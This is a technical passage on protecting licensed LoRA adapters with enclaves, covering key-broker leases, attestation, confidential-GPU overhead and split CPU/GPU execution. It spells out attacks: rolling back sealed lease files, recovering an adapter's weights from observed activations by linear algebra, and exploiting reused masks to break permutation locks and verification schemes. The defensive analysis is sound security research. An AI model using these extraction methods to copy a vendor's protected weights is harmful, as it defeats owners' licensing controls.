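The loader could also treat a refused renewal as a stop order. In the example, a hospital that did not try to interfere would then lose the adapter at hour six instead of hour 24. Restarting the server would also end the hospital's use of the adapter early, because the enclave would need the key again and the broker would refuse to release it. But neither a lease nor a stop order can prevent the use of weights that somebody extracted from the enclave before hour three.

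### Clocks and restored files

An enclave can't rely on the server's clock to time its lease, because the hospital can set that clock back. Siddique notes that WCM deployments need a suitable time source. The broker can put the current time in its signed replies, but the enclave also has to measure the time between replies. Recent Intel and AMD server processors can give a confidential virtual machine a time counter that the hypervisor can't change.

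The enclave should count a new lease from when it sends the renewal request, not from when it receives the reply. Suppose it requests another 24 hours at hour 18, and the hospital holds back the broker's reply until hour 23. If the enclave counts from the reply, the new lease ends at hour 47 instead of hour 42. Each request also needs a new challenge, or the hospital could record one approval and replay it every day.

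Restarts could also let the hospital keep using the key after its lease has lapsed. The loader may save the key and the lease on disk, sealed to the chip, so that it can restart without the broker. The hospital could copy this file at hour one, wait for the lease to lapse, and then restore the copy. The file is genuine and decrypts correctly, so an enclave with no other record of the time would treat the lease as having 23 hours left. The hospital could repeat this rollback indefinitely. The rollback would also reset a count of the scans the hospital had analysed.

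The simplest defence is not to save the key or the lease, so that every restart requires the broker's approval. If that is impractical, the enclave can use a counter that only goes up, kept by the broker or in a chip such as a TPM. Each time the enclave saves its state, it raises the counter and stores the new value in the saved file. It rejects any file with an older value. A chip in the hospital's server must resist tampering by the hospital, while a counter kept by the broker requires a connection.

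### Sites without a connection

A remote clinic's connection may not be reliable enough to renew a lease every day. Its staff could instead carry a challenge displayed by the enclave to a connected computer, and bring back a signed 30-day lease from the owner's broker. The clinic could then keep using the adapter for up to 30 days after revocation, and a stop order would arrive only if somebody delivered it.

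The clinic could also have a broker on site, perhaps run by an independent company. This broker needs current certificates, lists of withdrawn certificates and reference values for approved software. Under Nvidia's guidance, the broker should refuse to release the key if any of these are missing or expired, so somebody has to bring in new copies regularly. A dishonest clinic could withhold a new list that named a stolen attestation key, and the broker would keep accepting that key until the old list expired. A shorter maximum age for the lists reduces this risk but requires more frequent deliveries.

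A power cut is a bigger problem at such a site than in a cloud data centre. After a restart, the enclave needs either a trustworthy record of how much of its lease remains or a new lease. If it has neither, the clinic cannot use the adapter until somebody can reach the broker.

### When the broker fails or closes

A hospital with an undisputed licence can still lose access if the broker is offline. Nvidia's tests require the service to fail closed in that case, with an error the operator can act on. In Asad and colleagues' system, existing certificates remain valid until they expire, so running programs can continue for a while, but new ones can't join.

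Asad and colleagues run more than one copy of the broker to make an outage less likely. If all the copies stop at once, the broker's signing key is lost, because it exists only in protected memory. The operator must then verify a new broker by hand, and every enclave must repeat its attestation. The adapter keys survive because the broker never stores them permanently. Nvidia's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* makes backup brokers the operator's responsibility and excludes them from the configuration it covers.

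The length of the lease determines how long an outage the hospital can withstand. If a lease lasts L hours and the enclave renews every r hours, the hospital can use the adapter for at most L hours after revocation and is certain to survive an outage shorter than L − r hours:

| Length of lease | Renewal attempt | Longest use after revocation | Outage the hospital is certain to survive |
|---|---|---|---|
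| 1 hour | Every 15 minutes | 1 hour | Up to 45 minutes |
| 24 hours | Every 6 hours | 24 hours | Up to 18 hours |
| 30 days | Every day | 30 days | Up to 29 days |

These figures assume that the server does not restart during the outage. Renewing more often leaves the hospital with more time on its lease when an outage begins, without extending how long it could use the adapter after revocation, so it has little reason to wait until a lease has nearly run out. For the radiology adapter, a 24-hour lease seems a reasonable compromise. A one-hour lease would make patient care depend too heavily on the owner's network, and a one-month lease would let a customer who had stopped paying use the adapter free for a long time.

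If the owner goes out of business and nobody takes over the broker, even a hospital that has paid years in advance loses the adapter when its last lease lapses. A careful hospital would ask for an escrow agreement, under which an independent company holds a copy of the master key and takes over the broker in defined circumstances. The owner must then trust that company with the key as well. The agreement must also specify what counts as closure, since an owner in financial trouble may leave the broker unattended for weeks before declaring bankruptcy.

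## Running the base model and adapter in one protected machine

Adapter owners don't need a separate key broker if they check the licensee's machine themselves. In November 2026, Li and colleagues described a complete service that works this way. It runs the base model, the adapter and all supporting software inside one confidential virtual machine hosted on Google Cloud and protected by Intel TDX.

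The adapter's user may also have confidential data. A hospital that sends patients' records to a cloud company's machine, for example, needs evidence of what software will read them. In this design, the adapter's owner and the hospital each verify the same enclave. The owner then releases the adapter's key, and the hospital sends its prompts. The hospital never receives the adapter, the owner never sees the prompts or answers, and the cloud company cannot read any of them.

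### Two approvals for one enclave

The owner and the hospital first agree on a base model, its settings and its tokenizer. They include the tokenizer because it turns the hospital's text into numbers, so a different one could change the model's input even if the weights are unaltered.

Each party then opens its own TLS connection to the enclave and sends a random challenge. The enclave returns an attestation report containing the hash d, which ties together the challenge, the connection's public key and the log of what the machine loaded as it started. Each party releases its secret only if four conditions hold:

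- The signatures on the report are valid and lead back to Intel.
- Intel rates the machine's TDX firmware and attestation software as up to date.
- The measurements and boot log match the software that the party approved, and Secure Boot, which lets a computer start only signed software, is on.
- The party gets the same d when it computes the hash for its own connection.

Each party then signs d together with a statement of what it is approving. The enclave verifies this signature before it accepts a key or a prompt, so a stranger can't supply a different adapter in the owner's name.

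The boot log needs protection of its own, because somebody could edit it. As the machine starts, it adds a hash of each log entry to a register that software can extend but not overwrite:

new register value = SHA-384(old register value, hash of the entry)

Each party recomputes this chain from the log and compares the result with the register value in the signed report. A missing, extra or reordered entry gives a different result.

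An earlier system, *SeSeMI* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), also required both sides to approve, but through an intermediary. The model's owner and its user each verify a shared key service, which runs in Intel SGX and verifies the other enclaves for them. The owner specifies which user may run which model in which enclave software, and the user specifies which model and software may read the requests. *SeSeMI* needs the intermediary because its cloud platform creates short-lived enclaves on demand, and customers can't contact these directly. An intermediary also suits an owner with hundreds of customers, but it gives both sides one more component to trust than direct checking does.

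Both systems still require the hospital to trust the software that reads its prompts. In Nvidia's reference design, the model's provider supplies the virtual machine image, and Nvidia lists a malicious image among the threats the design does not address. In Li and colleagues' system, the hospital approves the image itself, but this only helps if somebody it trusts has examined the code. *Tyche* (2025) instead divides a cloud machine into isolated compartments. The program that runs the model is in a compartment that can communicate only with a second one, which decrypts the prompts and encrypts the replies, so the program has no way to send the prompts elsewhere. The model's owner can confirm that nobody else can read the first compartment's memory.

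### Loading the bytes that passed the check

Programs often check a file and then reopen it by name to use it. Whoever controls the storage can swap the file in between, and the program will load something it never checked. Li and colleagues' loader avoids this by reading the base weights, tokenizer and settings into memory, hashing those copies, and passing the same copies to OpenVINO, which runs the model. It also decrypts the adapter in memory and never writes the decrypted version to disk.

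The virtual machine blocks most of the ordinary ways weights could leak from memory. It has no swap file, crash dumps or debugger, and nobody can add modules to its kernel. The researchers have test versions with diagnostic options, but these have different measurements, so an owner can refuse them.

An adapter can pass all these checks and still do nothing. If the software sets the scale α/r to zero, for example, the hospital pays for a specialist model and gets answers from the free one. The loader therefore checks the name, shape and number type of each matrix, as well as the rank and scale, before it attaches the adapter. Li and colleagues also compared the model's output with the adapter at its normal scale of 2, at a scale of zero, and turned off. The normal scale changed the answers, while the zero scale gave exactly the same tokens as no adapter. They ran this comparison on a local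 computer with only two prompts, for the 4B and 8B models (4 and 8 billion weights). This is enough to detect an adapter that has no effect, but not one that works badly.

### Results on Google's machines

The researchers trained adapters for three models and three tasks: filling in hotel and restaurant bookings from a conversation, summarising conversations, and drafting minutes of council meetings. The adapters supplied most of the booking skill. In tests on a separate workstation, the 8B model's booking adapter raised the share of dialogue turns with every detail correct from 17% to 65.75%.

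They then compared the protected service with the same model and adapter running in the same virtual machine without the service. For every model, both setups gave identical output on all 400 dialogue turns, 100 summaries and 32 sets of minutes. The table shows the other results from their larger machine, which had 32 GB of memory.

| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue turns with every detail right | 60.25% | 64.25% | 66.50% |
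| Time per request through the service (seconds) | 1.824 | 6.837 | 11.066 |
| Time for the model alone (seconds) | 1.593 | 6.567 | 10.803 |
| Added time (seconds) | 0.231 | 0.270 | 0.263 |
| Memory in use (gibibytes) | 6.90 | 21.61 | 29.32 |
| From receiving the key to being ready (seconds) | 9.40 | 19.19 | 28.98 |
| From reboot to being ready (seconds) | 92–129 | 147–200 | 158–182 |

The service added about a quarter of a second regardless of model size, because nearly all the delay arose outside the model. That figure includes network delay, since the computer sending the requests was outside Google's cloud. On the smaller machine, which had 16 GB and ran only the 0.6B model, the service added an average of 0.167 seconds over 12 restarts, and the model itself ran no slower. These comparisons don't measure any slowdown from TDX, since both versions ran inside it.

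The verifiers accepted all 144 sessions in the 12-restart test. The most informative result was an unplanned refusal. Before one test of the 8B model, an automatic update changed three boot log entries for the boot loader, the program that starts the operating system. Intel still rated the platform as up to date, but the log no longer matched the approved one, so the verifier withheld the adapter's key. The update was harmless, but an attacker's change to the boot loader would look much the same.

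The loader also rejected packages with the wrong identifier, hash, key or size, though the researchers ran these tests on a local computer. They did not test the cloud service against a hostile operator.

### The cost of running on a CPU

A quarter of a second is short compared with the time an ordinary processor takes to run the model. Li and colleagues ran the 8B model in llama.cpp on different hardware, using the same compressed weights, adapter and 400 prompts. The TDX machine produced 1.98 tokens per second, compared with 72.45 on an Nvidia H20 GPU in confidential mode. An average answer took 15.1 seconds on the TDX machine and 0.41 seconds on the H20.

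The H20 test measured speed. The researchers first checked a signed report from the GPU, but they did not repeat the two-sided release of key and prompt on that machine. They did not run the H20 with its protection off, so they could not measure how much the protection slows it. To combine the GPU's speed with the two approvals, both parties would have to verify the processor and GPU together before releasing anything, as the broker does in Nvidia's key-release procedure.

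The H20's answers differed from the TDX machine's on 4 of the 400 prompts. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, which can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. An owner who tests a service by comparing its answers with reference answers should therefore allow for a few differences.

TDX itself accounts for little of the slowness. *Confidential LLM Inference*, a study from ETH Zurich, ran Llama 2 models on server processors with 32 or 60 cores. On a single 32-core processor, TDX reduced performance by 5.5–10.7% compared with running on the same computer without a virtual machine, including 1.8–5.4% from the virtual machine itself. SGX reduced performance by 4.8–6.2%. Every setup still took less than 200 milliseconds per token, which is roughly the speed at which people read. Li and colleagues' larger machine had only eight virtual processors and took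 about half a second per token in the llama.cpp test.

Adding processors does not always help. When the ETH researchers spread a model over two processors in one server, TDX's overhead rose to 12–24% and SGX's to as much as 230%. The processors encrypt the data passing between them, and the software did not reliably keep data in the memory nearest the processor using it.

A CPU can still be cheaper. At the cloud prices in the ETH study, a confidential H100 cost up to twice as much per token as a CPU when it handled one small request at a time, because most of the GPU was idle. The CPU's price advantage disappeared at 128 simultaneous requests. Li and colleagues recommend their CPU service for work that can wait, such as drafting minutes or reviewing compliance, and for interactive use of the 0.6B model. The 8B model handles about five requests a minute, which would be too slow for a radiologist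 waiting for an answer.

### The cost of a confidential GPU

Estimates of how much GPU protection slows a model range from almost nothing to more than a third. The ETH researchers found a loss of 4–8% on an H100, which shrank as the workload grew. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) found that the output of Mistral-7B at ten requests per second fell by 15%, from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens per second. (They report 17.7% because they divide by the lower figure.) The first token took 22% longer with this model and 28% longer with a larger one.

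The protected machine also reached its limit sooner. With the larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, it stopped improving at 32 simultaneous requests, while the unprotected machine improved until about 40. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15–25% extra capacity as a starting point. They ran their tests with Secure Boot off, so Li and colleagues' verifier would not have released a key to their machine.

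The cause of the delay is clearer on newer GPUs. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, found that an Nvidia B300 calculated at 99.8% of its normal speed in confidential mode. The delay came from moving data between the protected virtual machine and the GPU. Each transfer has a fixed set-up time, which they measured at about a third of a millisecond, and transfers that would normally overlap have to run one at a time. Standard software makes many small transfers at once because this is efficient on an unprotected GPU.

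Changing one scheduling option in vLLM raised output from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second. The same model reached 4,522 without protection. These are mostly single measurements, but the effects are large. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* found an even wider range on the B200:

| Study | GPU | Output lost in confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| *Confidential LLM Inference* | H100 | 4–8% |
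| Wang and colleagues | H100 | 15–17% at a fixed rate of requests |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | About 1% under light load, 13–28% under heavy load |
| *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* | B200 | 34–39% with standard software, under 1% in most tests with patched software |

The B200 figures are for a single GPU. With four or eight GPUs and long answers, the loss was about 1.5–3%, partly because the GPUs encrypt what they send to each other.

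The B200 study attributes much of the loss to the instructions that the main processor sends to the GPU, each of which takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. In an artificial test with 181 instructions per token, sending them separately made the protected GPU 2.41 times slower than an unprotected one. Recording the whole sequence in advance and sending it as one instruction reduced the slowdown to 1.04 times. Yin and Wang attribute the loss to small data transfers instead, at least for the model they examined most closely. Both studies trace the problem to communication between the main processor and the GPU, and both remove most of it with software changes.

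These benchmarks used models without adapters. An adapter that stays separate from the base model adds a multiplication for each of its thin matrices. The Qwen3-0.6B adapter has 392 of these matrices, so sending each multiplication separately could add 392 × 12 microseconds, or 4.7 milliseconds, per token. The owner's software could avoid most of this delay by recording the adapter's operations together with the model's, or by merging the adapter into the model inside the enclave.

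Loading can be slow too. A model with 120 billion weights took 287 seconds to load on the B300 with vLLM's usual method. Yin and Wang cut this to 8.4 seconds by opening several encrypted channels to the GPU in advance and using them in parallel.

An owner and a hospital could now build a two-sided GPU service from commercial parts. Lugani and Narjala (2026) announced in *Verifiable, private AI* that Google's Confidential Space is generally available with Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, the generation that includes the H100. Confidential Space is for organisations that do not want to reveal their data to each other or to Google. Customers can also have Intel verify the machine, so they don't have to rely on Google to vouch for its own hardware.

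### Sharing, updates and timing leaks

Li and colleagues put one base model and one adapter in each virtual machine. This makes it easy to tell who approved what, but every adapter needs its own copy of the base model. Ten adapters for the 8B model would need ten machines and about 293 gibibytes of memory. Ordinary services save most of that memory by attaching many adapters to one shared base model.

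Sharing an enclave would require separate keys for each owner and separate caches for each customer. To save time, a model server stores intermediate results for the start of a prompt and reuses them when another prompt begins the same way. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) explains that common servers look up these results by text alone, regardless of who sent it. A customer who gets an unusually fast reply can infer that somebody else recently sent the same opening. If two hospitals shared an enclave, one might learn about the other's prompts this way, and the TEE would not prevent it because both hospitals are legitimate users.

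Software updates are harder than with a single broker, because both the owner and the hospital must approve each new version, and either can delay an urgent repair. Operators must also turn off automatic updates like the one that caused the unplanned refusal.

Maintenance of the underlying computer also interrupts the service. Google Cloud says it can't move a running TDX machine of the type the researchers used to another computer, so it stops the machine for maintenance after seven days' notice. Both parties then have to verify the enclave again, and the owner has to release the key again. An owner without a broker must therefore keep a verifier online at all times, which is much the same job as running a broker. The researchers limit the length of each session but do not describe leases or revocation, so the owner's verifier would need those too for the licence to end on time.

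Li and colleagues also leave side channels open, including attacks like *TDXploit* and whatever the cloud company can infer from the timing and size of replies. The hospital is most at risk, because the tokenizer runs inside TDX, where Hornetz and colleagues reconstructed prompts from memory use. *OTRO* (2026) explains that the attacker has to find the tokenizer's tables only once, because the tables stay in the same place until the program restarts. If a service runs for weeks, the attacker has plenty of time to use that location. Hornetz and colleagues also built a tokenizer that hides which entries it reads. It is slower, but by an amount they consider acceptable. A hospital could require this kind of tokenizer before giving its approval.

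## Keeping only the adapter inside trusted hardware

Many GPUs have no confidential mode, and a CPU enclave is slow mainly because it has to run the whole base model. If the base model is public, only the adapter needs protection, and it accounts for a very small part of the computation. Split execution therefore runs the base model on an ordinary GPU and keeps the adapter in a CPU enclave.

The two sides exchange a pair of messages at each matrix that the adapter modifies:

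1. The GPU sends the enclave the current input to the matrix, a list of numbers x (an activation).
2. The GPU calculates W₀x. Meanwhile the enclave calculates ΔWx, where ΔW is the adapter's whole contribution, (α/r)BA.
3. The enclave returns ΔWx, and the GPU adds it to W₀x.

For a matrix with 2,048 inputs and 2,048 outputs, the GPU does about 4.2 million multiplications. A rank-8 adapter needs only 8 × (2,048 + 2,048) = 32,768, or 1/128 as many. Each message is only about 4 kilobytes, but the number of messages is a problem. Li and colleagues' adapter for Qwen3-0.6B modifies 196 matrices, so a 200-token answer would take 39,200 separate exchanges.

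Several systems divide the work in roughly this way. According to Li and colleagues, LoRATEE (Lin and colleagues, 2025) keeps many customers' private adapters in a TEE and runs the base model's matrix multiplications on an untrusted GPU. *SecureInfer* (2025) puts adapters and other sensitive parts of the model in an Intel SGX enclave. Its prototype, a modified Llama 2, ran up to 4.7 times faster than the same model run entirely inside a TEE. *Symbiosis* (2025) offers the base model as a shared service and runs each customer's adapter separately, partly so that customers can hide their adapters from the service provider.

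### PKUS

Cai, An and colleagues at Peking University describe a more complete system, PKUS, in *Trustworthy and Controllable Professional Knowledge Utilization in Large Language Models*. It is meant to let organisations such as law firms or manufacturers rent out their specialist knowledge to language model services without handing it over. Each adapter owner has a separate enclave on a server that someone else operates, and clients send prompts to that server.

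Cai and colleagues rejected confidential GPUs because all owners would share a single protected area. When each owner has a separate enclave, they can verify and erase their own adapter without affecting the others.

The owner first shrinks the adapter, because each of its pairs of thin matrices requires a calculation in the enclave and an exchange with the GPU for every token. During training, the software ranks the pairs by the size of their weights, switches off the lowest-ranked ones, and tests the model on examples held out from training. If the score has dropped by no more than a small margin, such as 0.5 or 1 percentage points, the software makes the cut permanent and tries a larger one. Otherwise it restores the last pairs it removed and stops pruning.

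The owner then hands over the adapter in these steps:

1. The operator starts an enclave from a public software image with a reproducible build.
2. The owner and the operator agree on a plan. It names the base model and the owner, and lists the clients who may use the adapter. Each client's entry is a lease that can include an expiry date and a maximum number of requests.
3. The operator passes a hash of the plan to the enclave when it starts, and the hash appears in the attestation report. An owner or client can therefore see which rules the enclave is following as well as which software it is running.
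4. The owner and the enclave agree on a session key that depends on both the measurement and the plan's hash. The owner encrypts the adapter under this key with AES-GCM and sends it to the enclave.
5. To add or remove a client later, the owner sends a signed update. The enclave changes its list and issues a new attestation report with the new hash.

The third step addresses a weakness of ordinary attestation, in which two enclaves with the same software but different licence terms can have the same measurement. However, Cai and colleagues do not say which clock the enclave uses to check whether a lease has expired, so an owner would still need one of the trusted time sources that other leases depend on.

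The code that carries out and confirms a stop order is part of the measured software, so the owner can inspect it before handing anything over. The code overwrites the adapter, the client list and any intermediate results, and is written so that a compiler can't remove those steps.

### Speed and accuracy

Cai and colleagues tested PKUS with GPT-2 Large and Llama-3.2-1B, two small models, on three tasks: judging whether film reviews were positive, deciding whether one sentence followed from another, and answering questions about Wikipedia passages. The server had two Nvidia RTX 3090 GPUs, which are consumer cards, and an AMD processor with SEV, the predecessor of SEV-SNP.

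Pruning removed 61–80% of the adapter weights, leaving between 0.9 and 1.7 million for Llama. On every task, accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the better of full fine-tuning and an ordinary adapter. The table shows the average time per request over the three tasks.

| | GPT-2 Large (seconds) | Llama-3.2-1B (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model on an unprotected GPU | 7.1 | 5.2 |
| PKUS | 12.0 | 8.3 |
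| Whole model in a CPU enclave | 69.1 | 86.2 |
| Homomorphic encryption | 5,156 | 5,944 |

PKUS was about ten times as fast as the CPU enclave for Llama, but took 60% longer than the unprotected GPU. That slowdown is about as bad as the worst results for whole models on confidential GPUs, and much worse than most. Split execution therefore makes most sense on GPUs without a confidential mode, like the ones in this test.

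Most of the speed comes from combining messages. The enclave has to process activations for several matrices in the same part of a layer at about the same time, so PKUS sends them in one message and returns the results together. In a separate question-answering test, the full system took 10.4 seconds per request. A version that ran the GPU and enclave in parallel but sent each activation separately took 124.2 seconds, longer than running everything in the CPU enclave (83.8 seconds).

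A client can also use several owners' adapters at once. PKUS sends the same activation to each enclave and averages the results, so the base model runs only once. To test this, Cai and colleagues divided each training set into four parts and trained an adapter on each. For Llama, accuracy on film reviews rose from 78.8% with one adapter to 95.7% with all four, almost matching a single adapter trained on the whole set. On Wikipedia questions, the score rose only from 71.0% to 76.1%, compared with 88.2% for the adapter trained on the whole set.

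These four adapters were trained for the same task. Averaging a radiology adapter with a legal one could work much less well, because each would have half strength wherever both were active.

### Recovering an adapter from its inputs and outputs

The operator could work out the adapter's weights, although the enclave never sends them out and Cai and colleagues conclude that the operator can't see them. The operator's GPU has both the adapter's input x and its output ΔWx, and enough pairs of these reveal ΔW. This is a deduction from the design of PKUS, not a report of an actual attack.

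Suppose an adapter has two inputs and two outputs, and its hidden matrix ΔW has rows (3, 6) and (1, 2). The operator doesn't know these four numbers but sees two exchanges:

- The GPU sends (1, 1), and the enclave returns (9, 3).
- The GPU sends (1, 2), and the enclave returns (15, 5).

Writing the first row of ΔW as (a, b) gives the operator two equations, a + b = 9 and a + 2b = 15. Subtracting the first from the second gives b = 6, so a = 3. For the second row (c, d), the equations c + d = 3 and c + 2d = 5 give d = 2 and c = 1, so the operator now has the whole matrix.

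The two inputs have to be linearly independent, which means that neither is a multiple of the other. If the second input had been (2, 2), the enclave would have returned (18, 6), and the operator would have learned nothing new. With more inputs the rule is that no activation may be a weighted sum of the others. If the operator writes n independent activations of length n as the columns of a matrix X, and the enclave's answers as the columns of Y, then Y = ΔW·X and

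ΔW = Y·X⁻¹

Recovering an adapter for a matrix with 2,048 inputs therefore takes about 2,048 independent activations. The model produces one activation per token at each matrix, so 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words of English, could be almost enough. The same text supplies equations for every adapted matrix. In practice the operator would want more text, because repeated words add little in the first layer and matrices with more inputs need more activations. A hospital using its radiology adapter normally would probably generate enough text within a day.

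The adapter's low rank does not reduce the number of activations needed for an exact copy. The operator could tell from a few answers which outputs the adapter can produce, but not how it treats kinds of input that have not yet come up. An inexact copy may still be good enough, since it would work on text similar to what the operator had already seen.

An operator who controls the GPU's software can also make up activations. If it sends a 1 followed by 2,047 zeros, the enclave returns the first column of ΔW. Moving the 1 along one place at a time gives the remaining columns. The enclave could refuse such inputs, but the operator could still recover ΔW using activations from ordinary text. Having the enclave do the addition and return only W₀x + ΔWx wouldn't help either, because the operator has the public base model and can subtract W₀x.

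Rounding makes recovery harder when activations are nearly dependent. Suppose the second input in the example had been (1, 1.01). The exact answer would be (9.06, 3.02), but an enclave that rounds to one decimal place would return (9.1, 3.0). The operator would then calculate badly wrong rows of (−1, 10) and (3, 0). Real models round much less coarsely, but their activations often resemble one another.

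The operator can reduce the effect of rounding errors by collecting more activations than necessary and finding the matrix that best fits them all, so that the errors partly cancel out. Knowing that the adapter has rank 8 also helps, because the operator can discard any part of the estimate that is inconsistent with that rank. The owner could add random noise to the enclave's answers, but this also averages out, and collecting 100 times as many activations reduces the error to about a tenth. Meanwhile, the noise makes every answer worse for the paying customer.

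Mixing several adapters hides the individual ones better. An operator who sees only the average of four owners' results can recover only the average of their four matrices, which is still enough to copy the combined service. The operator might also be able to separate the adapters by comparing requests from clients licensed for different combinations.

PKUS gets less benefit from mixing than it could. Cai and colleagues say the runtime sends activations to the enclaves, then collects and averages the results. If the runtime is outside the enclaves, the operator sees each owner's results before they are mixed. Pruning also weakens the protection. After each owner removes most of their adapter, many matrices may have only one owner's adapter left, so averaging would not hide that owner's result.

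Cai and colleagues do not consider what the GPU could work out from the messages. Their security analysis compares PKUS with cryptographic methods in general terms. The authentication codes they add to the messages would not help, because the GPU's software is the legitimate sender. A limit on the number of requests would have to be extremely low to help, because a single long report can supply hundreds of activations. Revoking the licence would not affect a copy that the operator had already reconstructed.

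The hospital's prompts are also exposed if another company runs the server, because the base model processes them on an unprotected GPU.

### Hiding the activations with masks

The usual answer is to keep the real activations inside the enclave. The enclave adds a random list of numbers m, the mask, and sends the GPU x + m. The GPU multiplies this by the base matrix and returns

W₀(x + m) = W₀x + W₀m

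The enclave subtracts W₀m and adds the adapter's contribution, ΔWx. It then does the small calculations between matrix multiplications and masks the next activation. The GPU never receives the adapter's input or output, so the operator has no input-output pairs from which to solve for ΔW.

For this to be secure, x + m must reveal nothing about x. The software can achieve this by converting the numbers to integers and using clock arithmetic, in which values wrap around at a large prime. If the mask m is random and the enclave uses it only once, every masked value is equally likely, whatever the real activation x is.

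The enclave needs W₀m in order to subtract it, but calculating W₀m takes as many multiplications as calculating W₀x, the work the GPU was supposed to do. Zhou and colleagues point out the same problem with random masks on the weights and call that approach "self-defeating".

Designers can avoid the extra work by preparing a few masks in advance. The enclave stores perhaps ten random masks, along with the result of multiplying each by W₀. For every activation, it adds the stored masks together in new random proportions to make a new mask, m. It then combines the stored results in the same proportions to get W₀m without another large multiplication. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, calculated that for one large matrix in LLaMA-3 8B, using ten stored masks reduces the memory needed per layer from about 224 megabytes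 to 0.7, and the time from 70 milliseconds to 0.23.

### Why reused masks fail

Combining stored masks in new proportions doesn't protect the input as well as generating new masks. Suppose the enclave has only one stored mask, (1, 1), and multiplies it by a different random number t each time. The GPU receives (x₁ + t, x₂ + t). It can't recover x₁ or x₂, but it can subtract one value from the other to compute x₁ − x₂ exactly, because the mask hides only the input's component along (1, 1).

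The matrix that Saini and colleagues studied has 14,336 inputs, so ten stored masks hide ten directions and leave 14,326 exposed. An attacker who has seen enough messages can identify the ten masked directions and ignore them.

Saini and colleagues used this to break a permutation lock. In a permutation lock such as TransLinkGuard, the owner shuffles the rows or columns of a secret model's weight matrices and gives the shuffled model to the customer. Only the TEE holds the right order, and it rearranges the activations to match. It must also mask the activations, or an observer could compare them before and after to see how the TEE had rearranged them.

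The researchers simulated TransLinkGuard's method with ten reused masks and assumed a perfect TEE. Once they had seen enough messages to identify the masks, they recovered the secret order every time. The table shows how long this took for one layer of each model.

| Model | Inputs to the matrix | Time to recover one layer's secrets (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B | 14,336 | 6.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21,504 | 14.3 |
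| LLaMA-3 70B | 28,672 | 25.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 53,248 | 100.7 |

LLaMA-3 8B has 32 layers, so at this rate the whole model would take a little over three hours. The attack program used only one processor thread, and a better version would be faster. The reconstructed 8B model scored 82.34% on school mathematics problems, the same as the original. It also ran at 240 tokens per second, compared with 18 for the protected version that a paying customer would use.

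Storing more masks does not prevent the attack. It still succeeded every time, and the time it took grew in proportion to the number of masks. Using a random selection of the stored masks for each message only made the attacker collect more messages. Memory also limits the number of masks. Saini and colleagues estimate that a TEE with 128 megabytes could hold at most 56 for the 8B model. Newer server TEEs have far more memory, but storing a hundred times as many masks would make the attack only about a hundred times as long.

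TransLinkGuard protects secret weights on the GPU, whereas split execution puts only public weights there. However, a split system that reused masks would still reveal most of each activation.

The same shortcut also undermines checks on the GPU's work. An operator could alter the base model's calculations, which in a hospital might change a diagnosis. Some systems guard against this by mixing in test inputs for which the TEE already has the correct outputs. If the TEE makes these tests from a small stored set, the operator can learn to recognise them, process them correctly and tamper with everything else. Saini and colleagues demonstrated this in a simulation of one such system, Soter.

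### The cost of fresh masks

Using a fresh mask for every activation would defeat this attack. Saini and colleagues measured the slowdown on a server with Intel SGX and an Nvidia A100 GPU. With a 128-token prompt, LLaMA-3 8B took 187 seconds to produce its first token with fresh masks, compared with 3.61 seconds with reused masks. Across their tests, fresh masks were 37 to 55 times slower. When the server handled eight requests at once, it produced half a token per second with fresh masks and 18.6 with reused masks.

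The enclave software used a single thread, so a more careful implementation could do better. But it would have to be far better to compete with a confidential GPU, which can protect the whole model with a small fraction of that overhead.

The enclave could instead prepare single-use masks while idle. For the matrix in this test, each mask and its result together contain 14,336 + 4,096 = 18,432 numbers, or about 74 kilobytes at four bytes each. Over 32 layers, that is 2.4 megabytes per token, so 1,000 tokens would need 2.4 gigabytes. This might suit a clinic that reads a few scans a day and leaves its server idle at night, but a busy hospital would soon run out of masks and have to wait for more.

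### Newer ways of disguising weights

An owner could also merge the adapter into the base model and disguise the merged weights before putting them on the GPU. *LoRO*, presented at NeurIPS in 2025, does this by adding low-rank masks to the weights. It builds the masks for every layer from a few shared pieces, which reduces the protected memory needed from gigabytes to tens of megabytes. Models protected this way took on average 1.49 times as long to run as unprotected ones, compared with 112 times for models run entirely inside the TEE.

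Zhou and colleagues' attack on disguised weights worked against LoRO and several similar schemes. The table gives the average accuracy of the resulting copies in ten tests with small language and image models.

| What the attacker had | Average accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|
| The public base model and a little task data | 62.5% |
| The same, plus weights disguised with LoRO | 90.6% |
| The same, plus weights disguised with TransLinkGuard | 90.6% |
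| The same, plus weights disguised with ArrowCloak, which combines several methods | 90.3% |
| The unprotected weights | 91.1% |

Unlike the attack by Saini and colleagues, this one relies on a public base model. The owner of an adapter for an open model has to worry about both.

Zhou and colleagues' own scheme resisted the attack on average, but results varied. For Qwen2.5-0.5B on film reviews, the copy reached 66.9%, compared with 51.2% without the disguised weights. The scheme is also slow. One block of BERT-Base, a small model from 2018, took 903 milliseconds, about the same as with ArrowCloak. The GPU's calculations took only 5 of those milliseconds, and the rest went to disguising data, moving it back and forth, and restoring the results.

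*SLIM*, a 2026 ICML paper by Wang, Guan and colleagues, tries to reduce this traffic by mixing and shuffling the weights so that disguised activations can pass through several layers in a row before they return to the TEE. They report that the method runs up to 13.8 times faster than earlier schemes and resists attempts to recover the weights. Zhou and colleagues did not test SLIM. LoRO also did well in its developers' own security tests, but Zhou and colleagues published their attack on it less than a year after it was presented.

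## Gating by the service or by altering the weights

Encryption suits an owner who wants to give other people the adapter file. A service that keeps its models on its own servers can give users different capabilities without sending them any model files. Some researchers instead alter the model so that part of it works only with a key. Most of these schemes assume that users can only send prompts and read the answers. The table shows what happens when a user has the weights and controls the machine.

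| Method | Does the protection hold if the user has the weights and controls the machine? |
|---|---|
| The service attaches a specialist adapter for authorised users | No, the user can attach any adapter |
| The service attaches adapters that make the model refuse | No, the user can leave them off |
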